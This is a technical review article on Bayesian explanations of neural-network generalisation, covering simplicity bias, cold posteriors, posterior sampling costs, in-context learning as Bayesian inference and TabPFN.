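Complicated functions greatly outnumber simple ones, which counteracts a preference for simplicity. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. If the probability of each function halves with every extra bit, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If the probability halves only every two bits, functions that are 20 bits more complex are each a thousand times less probable but a million times more numerous, so as a group they are a thousand times more likely to turn up.

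Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Nature Communications, 2025), tested whether weakening networks' bias towards simple functions makes them generalise worse. Their networks had ten hidden layers of 40 units and learned functions of seven on-off inputs. These inputs have 128 combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions. The hidden units applied tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. Increasing the spread of the initial weights weakens the simplicity bias in networks with tanh units, but hardly changes it in networks whose units replace negative values with zero.

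With a standard deviation of one, 100 million random networks were spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity. With a standard deviation of eight, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but there were so many more complicated functions that most random networks computed one of those.

They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. On simple target functions, the networks with the wider spread made many more errors and usually learned functions more complicated than the target. The networks with the narrower spread usually learned functions simpler than the target. On very complicated targets, both kinds did badly.

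The experiment also tested whether Bayes' rule could predict the results. A function that is wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of inputs fits $m$ random training examples with probability about $(1-\epsilon)^m$, which is about one in 850 for an error rate of 10% and 64 examples. Multiplying an estimate of this probability by the prior for each level of complexity gave a predicted posterior, which closely matched the complexity of the functions that SGD found over 1,000 runs. A wider spread of initial weights also raised the test error on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, but those networks were too large for the same calculation.

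This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the prior and the trained networks changed as predicted. The test doesn't fully isolate the prior, because SGD starts from the initial weights, so changing their spread also changes the path of training. The successful prediction makes it less likely that the path alone explains the result, but the prediction was only about how complex the learned functions were.

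### Gradient descent in infinitely wide networks

In an infinitely wide network, mathematicians can compare training and the posterior exactly. In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced the neural tangent kernel, $\Theta(x,x')$, which measures how much a training step on input $x'$ changes the output for input $x$. In a suitably scaled network of infinite width, it stays fixed throughout training. If $f_0$ is the function that the random initial weights produce, gradient descent with squared error and very small steps ends at

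$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(y-f_0(X)\big)$$

where $X$ and $y$ are the training inputs and their targets. Training thus starts from a random draw from the prior and corrects its errors on the training examples.

When training changes only the output layer, the Gaussian process's own covariance $K$ replaces $\Theta$ in the formula, which then gives an exact sample from the posterior for data without noise. When training changes every layer, $\Theta$ and $K$ generally differ, as Jaehoon Lee and colleagues pointed out in 2019, and the trained networks are not posterior samples. Suppose the only training example has a target of 1. If a new input is 0.5 times as similar to that example as the example is to itself under $K$, but 0.4 times under $\Theta$, the posterior's average prediction is 0.5 and the trained networks' is 0.4.

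On MNIST, Mingard and colleagues found that the neural tangent kernel had an average error of 1.69%, close to the Gaussian process's 1.61%. But the functions that never appeared in ten million samples from the tangent kernel made up 22.5% of the posterior's probability and 34.2% of SGD's. So real, finite-width networks resembled the posterior more closely than the infinite-width theory of their training did. Mingard and colleagues suspected that the theory's infinitely small learning rate was responsible. The comparison also partly answers the worry that any two good classifiers would match, since it shows that two methods with nearly equal error rates can choose quite different functions.

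A harder problem is that $\Theta$, like $K$, does not allow for feature learning. The posterior in Mingard's comparison belongs to an infinitely wide network, while the posterior of the actual 1,024-unit network might include learned features. This may hardly matter for telling odd digits from even ones, since the Gaussian process made fewer errors than SGD, but that task is a poor guide to tasks where learned features help. In the 2025 paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues expected feature learning to be an important reason why networks outperform other methods on large datasets, and thought SGD probably makes it possible.

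### Choosing networks at random

Guess-and-check avoids the Gaussian process. It draws random weights, keeps them if the network classifies every training example correctly, and otherwise tries again. The weights it keeps are exact samples from the finite network's posterior. But it can take many draws. If each new example rules out half of the remaining networks, finding one that fits 30 examples takes about a billion draws.

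Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that guess-and-check generalised about as well as gradient descent on very simple tasks. In 2024 Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein found instead that guess-and-check did worse than SGD on two-class tasks with up to 32 training examples. They attributed the earlier result to how Chiang's group had initialised the networks and scaled the loss. In 2026 Entao Yang and colleagues used simulation methods from physics on much larger training sets. In many of their tests, typical networks with a low training loss generalised at least as well as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD.

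Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied convolutional networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each restricted to +1 or −1, so that every network was one of a finite number. To count how many had each combination of training and test accuracy, they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate $g$ of how many networks have each combination of accuracies, and accepts a move with probability

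$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{g(\text{old accuracies})}{g(\text{new accuracies})}\right)$$

The walk therefore favours rare combinations until it visits all of them about equally often. By then, $g$ is a good estimate of the true proportions. Guess-and-check would typically give the most common test accuracy among networks with perfect training accuracy. The table compares that accuracy with the result of gradient training for the smallest network, on ten-class versions of the tasks.

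| Data | Training images | Random network | SGD | Gradient descent on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 56.3% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 69.4% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 75.7% | 76.4% |

The gap in accuracy between random networks and SGD shrank sharply between 30 and 300 images for all three network designs and both datasets. Mingard and colleagues had found a similar trend, with SGD matching the posterior more closely as they went from 1,000 to 20,000 images. Between 300 and 600 images the trend is less clear, since the gap grew slightly in three of the six cases. On MNIST, the random network's error count also rose relative to that of full gradient descent, from 1.7 times as high with 30 images to 2.2 times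 as high with 600.

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when there is little data, and that the network's design matters more as the amount of data grows. These results may not carry over to ordinary networks, because the largest training set had only 600 images and training binary weights requires a modified form of gradient descent. Larger tests would also take a lot of computing time, since each estimate for 300 or 600 images took between 11 and 27 days on a workstation with four or six graphics cards.

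Gradient descent and guess-and-check can also give different results in wide networks. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) studied networks that represent a table of numbers as a product of matrices. They proved that guess-and-check generalises worse as these networks get wider, and that gradient descent can generalise better than it does. This is probably because the table's entries become almost independent under the prior, like the outputs of Neal's infinite network, whereas gradient descent from small weights tends to find tables with a simple shared structure. They also proved that guess-and-check generalises better as the networks get deeper.

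Here SGD beats samples from the posterior, which is the opposite of the failure with noisy labels. A Bayesian could blame the prior, and may well be right, but it is the prior that random initial weights imply. Greater width does not always reduce performance, however. Pakman and colleagues found that their wider networks usually did better than the smallest ones under random sampling.

Random search is infeasible for language models. Scherlis and Belrose estimated a chance of one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ that random initial weights would behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a trained language model with 31 million weights. Their method measures how far the weights can move from their trained values in random directions before the predictions change noticeably. It probably underestimates the volume of weights that behave like the trained model, and therefore the chance of finding them.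 They also compared two image classifiers that both fitted the training data, one of which they had deliberately trained to do badly on certain held-out images. The classifier that generalised worse occupied a smaller volume, as the Bayesian explanation predicts.

Scherlis and Belrose still think real training probably does not sample the posterior exactly. Even on a simple bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent without noise squeezes the weights together much faster in steep directions than in flat ones, which gives the wrong distribution. They find more plausible the weaker claim that training reaches each region of good solutions about as often as its share of the prior implies, but distributes the weights wrongly within it. Their volume estimates can't confirm this, because the estimates don't measure how often training reaches each region. Measuring that would require estimating how many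 starting points lead to a given behaviour, which they propose as future work.

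## 2020 to 2026: What happens when a network's posterior is computed

If trained networks generalise well because SGD roughly samples from the posterior, the true posterior should predict at least as well as they do, and usually better, because the posterior predictive averages many networks while SGD produces only one. Testing this requires accurate samples from the posterior of a realistic network, and hardly anyone had the computing power to get them before 2020.

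Bayesian prediction has the lowest expected log loss if the prior matches how often each function is the right one and the likelihood correctly describes how the labels arise. If either is wrong, the predictions may be poor. Researchers usually choose a Gaussian prior on the weights because it is convenient. If the posterior predicts badly, the fault could therefore lie in the prior, the likelihood or the sampling.

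### Cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled the posteriors of two networks. ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. The other network combined convolutional and recurrent layers and judged whether film reviews from IMDB were positive. The researchers used a form of Langevin dynamics with momentum, run on random batches of data. For the photographs, they made 1,500 passes through the data and averaged the predictions of 27 networks sampled during the run.

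The averaged networks classified 88.2% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 92.2% for a single network after 200 passes of SGD. Wenzel and colleagues then sampled a tempered posterior,

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(P(D \mid w)\,P(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

As in Langevin dynamics, $T=1$ gives the ordinary posterior and lower temperatures sharpen it. If two hypotheses have posterior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.1 changes them to 0.98 and 0.02. Using this temperature is equivalent to counting every example ten times and dividing the variance of the Gaussian prior by ten, both of which violate Bayes' rule.

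For the photographs, accuracy and log loss were much better at temperatures below 0.1. Even at 0.0001, the averaged networks beat the single SGD network. For the reviews, accuracy at $T=1$ was about 82%, and the best temperatures were between roughly 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier papers on Bayesian networks had used some form of cooling, in one case because of a programming mistake. They knew of no published work in which deep Bayesian networks performed well at $T=1$.

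They first checked whether poor sampling was the cause. On small networks with artificial data drawn from the prior, their sampler agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the method Neal had introduced to neural networks, and $T=1$ gave the best predictions, as theory requires. But those networks had only ten units per layer and 100 training examples, so the agreement is weak evidence about ResNet-20. They also estimated that taking infinitely many samples at $T=1$ would reduce the log loss on photographs only from about 0.36 to 0.34.

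They suspected the prior more strongly. When they drew random weights for ResNet-20 from this prior, each network assigned nearly all the photographs to the same few classes. Changing the prior's variance did not remove the benefit of cooling. In a separate test with plain layered networks, the benefit grew with network size.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 chips

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, removed most of the doubt about batches by computing every gradient from all the training data. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. They used similar networks for the photographs and reviews, but replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch, and did not use data augmentation, the random flipping and cropping of training images.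 These two changes gave the networks a proper likelihood.

For CIFAR-10, each new sample took about 70,000 steps, and each step needed a full pass through the data. Three separate chains made about 50 million passes, or over 60 million including the early samples that the researchers discarded, while ordinary training took 500 passes. The network had fewer than 300,000 weights. At six FLOPs per multiplication, sampling took roughly 7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, over a thousand times as many as training AlexNet.

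The table compares Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with methods that need less computation. The corrupted images are test photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. Agreement is the share of ordinary test images on which a method chose the same class as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's own agreement figure compares one of its chains with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Agreement |
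|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% |
| One network trained by SGD | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Variational, independent Gaussian weights | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Langevin dynamics with batches | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |

At $T=1$ the posterior beat SGD by six percentage points, and the researchers found little sign that cooling helped. This reverses Wenzel's result, but the posterior still did not beat the best practical training. Wenzel's SGD network reached 92.2% with augmentation and batch normalisation, more than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo achieved without them.

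Lucius Bushnaq doubts that the chains sampled the true posterior. In *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, a post on LessWrong, he points to the study's own check on whether separate chains give the same distribution. About 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10 passed, but some individual weights differed greatly between chains. Bushnaq suspects that the chains jumped between regions too quickly and oversampled small regions that generalise badly.

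Bushnaq's concern about coverage is reasonable, since three chains could agree in their predictions and all miss the same large region. The mechanism he suggests is less convincing. A correct sampler that moved freely between regions would visit each in proportion to its probability, so the more likely problem is that the chains moved too little. Some differences between the chains' weights are also harmless, because swapping hidden units changes the weights without changing the function. Bayesian averaging clearly did better than SGD on ordinary test images in this study, whereas Bushnaq set out to explain why it generalised worse.

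### Corrupted images

The posterior lost nearly 19 points of accuracy on corrupted images, while the deep ensemble lost fewer than 12. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues traced this weakness to inputs that have a fixed relationship in the training data. The simplest case is a pixel that is zero (black) in every training image. The weights leading from it never affect the outputs during training, so their posterior equals their prior, and each sampled network draws them at random from that prior. If noise makes the pixel nonzero in a test image, these random weights disturb the prediction. Training with weight decay shrinks the same weights to zero, so noise in that pixel doesn't affect the prediction.

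Bayesian networks became more robust when given priors that allow little variation in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. Their failure on unfamiliar inputs therefore comes from the usual prior rather than from Bayes' rule. But it is still serious in practice, because people most want a Bayesian method's error bars when inputs are unfamiliar.

### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed it in 2017 as a simple alternative to Bayesian neural networks. Wilson and Izmailov argued in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that it is better seen as an approximation to the posterior predictive. Wilson had explained in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2019) that averaging helps when the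 networks compute different functions, since near-copies add little. Separate training runs usually reach different solutions, whereas a Gaussian approximation covers only the area around one.

The agreement figures partly support this view. The ensemble's predictions matched those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo about as closely as Langevin sampling's did, and more closely than the variational method's. But they still differed noticeably from the posterior's, and the ensemble did better on corrupted images because it did not match the posterior.

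Even with infinitely wide networks, an ordinary ensemble is not a set of posterior samples, because the tangent kernel differs from the prior's covariance. In *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh removed this mismatch by adding to each network a suitable random function that stays fixed during training. The ensemble members are then samples from a Gaussian process posterior. This adds little computation, but the guarantee holds only for infinite width.

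### Why cooling helps

**Augmentation** is the best-supported explanation, at least for photographs. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues reran Wenzel's code with and without it. Cooling to a temperature of 0.1 raised accuracy with augmentation and lowered it without, whichever type of normalisation they used. There were signs of this in Wenzel's own results. Without augmentation or batch normalisation, the best cold posterior was 87.8% accurate, compared with 87.1% at $T=1$, and the log losses were almost identical.

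Cooling gives the data more weight. One plausible reason this helps is that flipped and cropped copies of the images carry some extra information, while the sampler counts only the 50,000 originals. Augmentation can't explain the result for film reviews, however, because Wenzel's group did not use any there.

**Inaccurate approximation** may explain part of that case. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024) tested several methods on the same kind of network and reviews. Cooling helped a lot when the method approximated the posterior with a Gaussian, but only very slightly when it used Langevin-type sampling.

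In 2020 Laurence Aitchison proposed that cooling helps because of **curated labels**. The makers of datasets such as CIFAR-10 tend to discard images whose class is unclear. Suppose an image enters the dataset only if three people independently give it the same label. The correct likelihood is then the cube of the probability for one label, which is equivalent to cooling the likelihood to a temperature of one third. In 2021 Lorenzo Noci and colleagues confirmed that artificial curation can make cooling helpful, but they found no such effect in a real curated dataset. Curation is therefore a possible cause, but there is little evidence that it matters in practice.

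**Poor priors** remain a likely cause, though nobody has found one prior that fixes the problem everywhere. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) based new priors on the weights of networks trained by SGD. These priors often improved accuracy, but they reduced the benefit of cooling only in plain layered networks and slightly increased it in ResNets. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that cooling also helps in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of curated labels. Across 50 runs at each of five temperatures on simplified Atari games, colder posteriors clearly scored better.

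Noci's group found that augmentation, artificial curation and a bad prior could each make cooling helpful without the others, so they doubted that any single fix would work. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) links several of these causes through underfitting. A wrong prior or likelihood makes cooling helpful only if the resulting posterior fits the training data too loosely, because cooling gives the data more weight.

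Researchers also disagree about whether a cold posterior is Bayesian. Wilson and Izmailov suggested that it is the ordinary posterior of a model with a different likelihood. Wenzel's group replied that the class probabilities under that likelihood don't add up to one. At $T=0.5$, a network that gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would instead give them 0.81 and 0.01, leaving 0.18 unassigned. Assigning that 0.18 to an event that cannot happen would bring the total to one, but they called this "entirely non-Bayesian".

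*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* gives a better answer by changing the prior as well. The likelihood can be rescaled to sum to one, and the factor this takes out can be moved into the prior. That factor is 0.82 for the network above and only 0.5 for one that gives two labels equal probability, so the new prior favours weights that make confident predictions on the training inputs. This is sensible for photographs whose labels people rarely disagree about. But researchers usually choose the temperature that predicts best, so the posterior is Bayesian with a prior chosen after seeing the results. That gives little support to the claim that Bayes' rule explains why networks generalise.

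### The dispute over priors on weights

Around the end of 2019, an argument began on Twitter about whether a Gaussian prior on weights expresses any useful belief. Gelada and Buckman argued against this prior in a blog post, *A Sober Look at Bayesian Neural Networks*. They started from Zhang's finding that networks can memorise random labels. A network that has fitted a training set plus extra images with wrong labels gets the original set exactly right, as a good network does, but does badly on new images.

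Both networks give the training data a likelihood of one, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their priors. If the prior treats good and bad functions alike, no amount of training data can determine the label of an unseen image. Gelada and Buckman thought Gaussian priors probably have this defect, because such a prior gives nearby weight settings similar probabilities, and training moves the weights only a short way from their starting point whether the labels are right or wrong. They admitted that this part was speculation. If it was right, Bayesian networks might work only because their approximations were far from the true posterior.

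Wilson and Izmailov replied that the relevant prior is over functions, and that a network's design shapes this prior even if the prior on weights is simple. They distinguished a model's support, which is the range of datasets it could produce, from its inductive bias, which is how probable it makes each one. A NeurIPS (2020) reviewer summarising the argument noted that this distinction accounts for networks that can fit random labels. Such labels are within the model's support, but the prior can give them a very low probability.

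On this point Wilson and Izmailov have the stronger case. Comparing the prior at two weight settings ignores how much of weight space produces each function, and Mingard's experiments found that this volume differs enormously between functions. If the prior were indifferent, averaging over the posterior would give about 10% accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images, no better than guessing, but Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached nearly 90%. Even if Bushnaq is right that it sampled the posterior imperfectly, Pakman's counts of random networks that fit the training data also gave accuracies far above chance, without relying on a Gaussian approximation.

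Gelada and Buckman were right about a narrower point, that a Bayesian network's error bars are only as good as its prior and that supporters of these networks should have to show the prior is good. This can't be taken for granted. Wenzel's random ResNets put nearly every photograph into the same few classes, and on corrupted images, a prior that had worked well on familiar inputs made the Bayesian average fragile. Gelada and Buckman also complained that simple ensembles consistently beat Bayesian networks. Calling ensembles Bayesian answers this complaint only if they approximate the posterior, which they do only loosely.

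### What approximate Bayesian training costs now

Faster chips have made the 2021 experiment much less extraordinary. Its 7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs would take a single GB300 about eight days at 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second, 40% of the chip's peak. That speed assumes 16-bit numbers, which may be too imprecise for this kind of sampling. Even Wenzel's method, which needed less computation, was demanding at the time. According to the notes published with its code, *cold posterior bnn*, repeating the film-review experiment can take up to 15 days on one graphics card.

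Developers usually train large language models on most of their text only about once, so a single gradient computed from all the data would take as much computation as the entire training run. If one posterior sample still needed 70,000 such gradients, it would take as much computation as training the model 70,000 times. A larger network might well need more gradients per sample.

Better samplers help, but not nearly enough. In *Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior* (2022), Hron, Novak and colleagues transformed the weights so that the posterior of a very wide network closely resembles its prior, which is easy to sample. Their sampler explores faster as networks get wider, whereas most get slower, and it produced up to 50 times as many effectively independent samples. In 2025 Emanuel Sommer and colleagues started many chains from trained networks and used a newer form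 of Langevin sampling. Their method was up to ten times as fast as a standard version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* avoids random sampling by restricting the inner weights to a fixed set of values, which makes the posterior predictive an exact mixture of Gaussians. But the number of combinations of these values grows exponentially with the number of inner weights.

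Variational training now needs little more computation or memory than ordinary training. In 2024 Yuesong Shen and colleagues introduced IVON, which gives each weight a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and variance, as Hinton and van Camp had done. At each step it draws weights from these Gaussians and computes the gradient at those weights. It adds little overhead because it estimates the variances from running averages much like those Adam already keeps for each weight. IVON matched or beat Adam in training GPT-2, an early large language model, and ResNets for ImageNet, and gave better estimates of uncertainty.

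Assuming that the weights vary independently reduces the computation needed, but it can distort the posterior badly. In very wide networks with tanh units and Gaussian noise, the best approximation of this kind makes the same predictions as the prior, as if there had been no data. The mathematical bounds are too loose to show how far this affects networks of normal size. IVON's results suggest that it need not prevent good predictions, but they don't show that IVON comes close to the true posterior.

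MacKay's approach, now usually called the Laplace method, has also become practical for large networks. The main difficulty is still the matrix of second derivatives, which has a trillion entries for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. A common approximation replaces it with two matrices of a million entries each, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. Some researchers instead apply the method only to the last layer.

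All these methods can also increase the computation needed for predictions. Averaging 27 networks takes 27 times as much computation for every answer, which matters more for a chatbot with millions of users than for an experiment on test images. The Laplace method can sometimes avoid this by computing the spread of predictions from a formula.

In 2024 Adam Yang and colleagues used the Laplace method on Llama 2, a language model with seven billion weights. They adapted the model to multiple-choice questions by training small matrices added to its layers, then approximated the posterior of those matrices only. The resulting probabilities matched the model's accuracy much better, with little extra computation. But the method captures only the uncertainty about the adaptation, because it treats the original weights as known exactly.

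## 2021 to 2026: Networks trained on many tasks as Bayesian predictors

One way a network could be Bayesian, described in the first section, is by updating on its input while its weights stay fixed. To learn to do this, it has to train on data from many tasks, which serve as the hypotheses. Researchers call this amortised inference because one long training run replaces a separate Bayesian calculation for every new dataset.

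### Why log loss leads to Bayes' rule

Suppose a computer produces training sequences by repeatedly picking a new coin and tossing it three times. Each coin's chance of heads, $\theta$, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The network must predict each toss from the earlier ones without receiving $\theta$.

The first two tosses are both heads in $\int_0^1\theta^2\,d\theta = 1/3$ of the sequences, and all three are heads in $\int_0^1\theta^3\,d\theta = 1/4$. So three-quarters of the sequences that begin with two heads continue with a third. Log loss is lowest when the output matches the true frequency, so the best output after two heads is 0.75. Its expected loss on the third toss is 0.81 bits, compared with 1 bit for an output of 0.5 and 0.94 bits for 0.9.

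A Bayesian with a uniform prior over $\theta$ would also predict 0.75. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, both answers are $(h+1)/(n+2)$. They agree because coins that favour heads produce more of the sequences that begin with two heads, in proportion to the likelihood. A network that learns what usually follows a given beginning therefore learns the posterior predictive without being programmed with Bayes' rule.

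Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out the general argument. If $q(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to a sequence $x$, its expected log loss over all tasks is

$$-\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_x P(x \mid \theta)\log q(x) = -\sum_x P(x)\log q(x) = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,q)$$

where $P(x)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)P(x \mid \theta)$. The first term on the right is the entropy of the sequences, which the network cannot change. The second is zero only when $q=P$, and $P$ is the Bayesian mixture of all the tasks. The share of training sequences that come from each task acts as its prior. If the tasks were all computer programs, with shorter ones more common, the best predictor would be Solomonoff induction.

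A real network matches this predictor only if it has enough capacity to represent it, including enough memory to keep a summary of the data, such as the counts of heads and tails. Training also has to find weights close to the minimum, and new tasks have to come from the same distribution as the training tasks. If every real coin is nearly fair, a network trained on all possible biases will react too strongly to a short run of heads, as would a Bayesian with the same poor prior. Ortega and colleagues add that nothing guarantees good predictions on sequences longer than those in training.

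They tried this with 20 LSTM units. An LSTM is a recurrent network that carries a memory from one input to the next. They trained it on 100,000 sequences of ten coin tosses. When they plotted its memory states, the points formed a grid much like a table of head and tail counts.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared LSTMs with exact Bayesian solutions on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, in which the learner repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. On all 14 tasks, the trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian solutions.

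They also fitted a small network to translate the LSTM's memory into the Bayesian's summary of the data, and the translated memories gave nearly the right outputs. Translating the Bayesian's summary into the LSTM's memory worked less well. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because an LSTM may store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads differently, whereas a Bayesian needs only the number of heads and tails. The match between memories is weaker evidence than the match between outputs, because on the bandit tasks even untrained networks had memories that were easy to match to the Bayesian's. This is probably because a random network also keeps a distinct trace of everything it receives.

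### Inferring what a text is about

Language models train on documents instead of coin tosses, and nobody labels the tasks. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that the hidden variable is a concept shared by a whole document. A short biography, for example, typically gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer from the earlier words what kind of document it is processing.

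A prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then begins a sentence about Marie Curie, gives evidence for the same concept. The ideal prediction is

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

which is the posterior predictive with concepts as the hypotheses. As examples accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the right concept, and the model completes the sentence with "Polish".

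But such prompts are unnatural. In a real biography, an occupation would follow "German", not another person's name. Xie and colleagues modelled each concept as a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and produces a symbol from each. They proved that the most probable output becomes the right one as the number of examples grows, if each example gives more evidence for the right concept than the unnatural joins between examples can give against it. Suppose each example is ten times as probable under the right concept as under a rival, and each join can favour the rival by at most a factor of three. The odds in favour of the right concept improve at least 3.3-fold per example, so after five examples, even odds become about 400 to one.

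The proof assumes a model that has learned the training distribution perfectly, so it is mainly a result about the data. In experiments on artificial text, transformers and LSTMs learned in context, but not when the shared concepts were removed from the data. Larger models also learned better in context than smaller ones with the same training loss, which the theory does not explain. The models' results depended on the order of the examples, too. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Bayes' rule, because order can matter in a hidden Markov model, unlike in a series of coin tosses.

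A theory that measures how far a real network falls short has to separate its own errors from the uncertainty that even an ideal learner would have. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, a paper first posted in October 2025, do this for squared error:

$$\text{expected error} = \text{Bayes gap} + \text{posterior variance}$$

In the coin example, the posterior for $\theta$ after two heads has a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.0375. If a network outputs 0.8 as its estimate of $\theta$, its expected squared error is $(0.8-0.75)^2 + 0.0375 = 0.04$. More training can remove only the 0.0025 from the first term, since reducing the variance requires more tosses.

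They bound the Bayes gap, ignoring constants and logarithms, by

$$m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N}$$

where $m$ is the number of features the network learns, $N$ is the number of training prompts, $p$ is the number of examples in each, $d$ is the number of values in each example and $\alpha$ measures how smooth the ideal predictor is. With $\alpha=1$ and $d=10$, halving the first term takes 32 times as many features, which in turn need more training data to keep the second term small. If the training data mix several types of task, uncertainty about the type disappears exponentially fast as examples arrive. If the inputs come from a different distribution than in training, the bound on the Bayes gap rises in proportion to the distance between the two distributions.

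The paper's title claims more than these results establish. The results apply to a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention. They also assume that training finds the best fit to its data, and do not show that gradient descent does this.

### Prior-data fitted networks and TabPFN

In 2021 Samuel Müller and colleagues turned the mechanism into a practical method, which they called prior-data fitted networks. The designer writes a program that generates artificial datasets and serves as the prior. A transformer trains on these datasets by predicting hidden labels in each one from the remaining examples. It can then make predictions for a real dataset without further training. The group showed that such networks can approximate Gaussian processes and small Bayesian neural networks.

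The best-known example is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, generated about 100 million artificial tables to train it. For each table, their program draws a random diagram of causes and effects, with a random function on every arrow, such as a small neural network or a decision tree. It sends random noise through the diagram to produce the rows, and picks some variables as the columns and one as the target. Exact Bayesian prediction would require averaging over every possible diagram and function, which is infeasible. *TabClustPFN* (2026), which extends the method to sorting data into groups, describes TabPFN's output as an approximation to that average.

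For 20 years the usual choice for tables had been gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Hollmann and colleagues compared TabPFN with these and other methods on 57 datasets with up to 10,000 rows. On classification, TabPFN did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest rivals did after four hours of tuning. With tuning, TabPFN averaged 0.952 on classification and CatBoost, the best of the tree methods, averaged 0.822, on a scale from 0 for the worst method on each dataset to 1 for the best. Such a scale can make small differences look large, and CatBoost still won on some datasets.

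The 2.8 seconds do not include training the network, which took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards, or 2,688 card-hours. If one card-hour is roughly equivalent to an hour on the ordinary processor that tuned the rival methods, the computing time TabPFN saves matches its training time after about 670 datasets. A single laboratory might never analyse that many, but all users share the same trained network. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report from the model's developer, Prior Labs, puts downloads across all versions at more than three million.

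Unlike the posterior sampling of the previous section, this arrangement does not have to start again for every new dataset. In the newest version, the computation for the most demanding stage grows as the square of the number of rows, whereas for exact prediction with a Gaussian process it grows as the cube. A model of this kind can process a million rows in under two minutes on one Nvidia H100 chip, and then needs at most a few milliseconds per prediction.

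Training these networks has become more demanding. Prior Labs trained TabPFN-3 on more than eight trillion tokens of artificial data. The company reports that the model beat each of three tuned tree methods at least 80% of the time on a public benchmark of 51 datasets, and beat AutoGluon, a combination of many models tuned for four hours, 56% of the time.

Other researchers have found more mixed results. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets about loan defaults and on six of seven about the size of the losses. But *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compared TabPFN-3 with XGBoost, another tree method, on eight medical datasets. XGBoost scored 0.819 against 0.792 on one large set of intensive-care records and 0.792 against 0.759 on another, and the two were roughly level on the other six. *Established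 machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* also found no clear advantage for the newer models. This may be because hospital records differ from the data the artificial prior tends to generate, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

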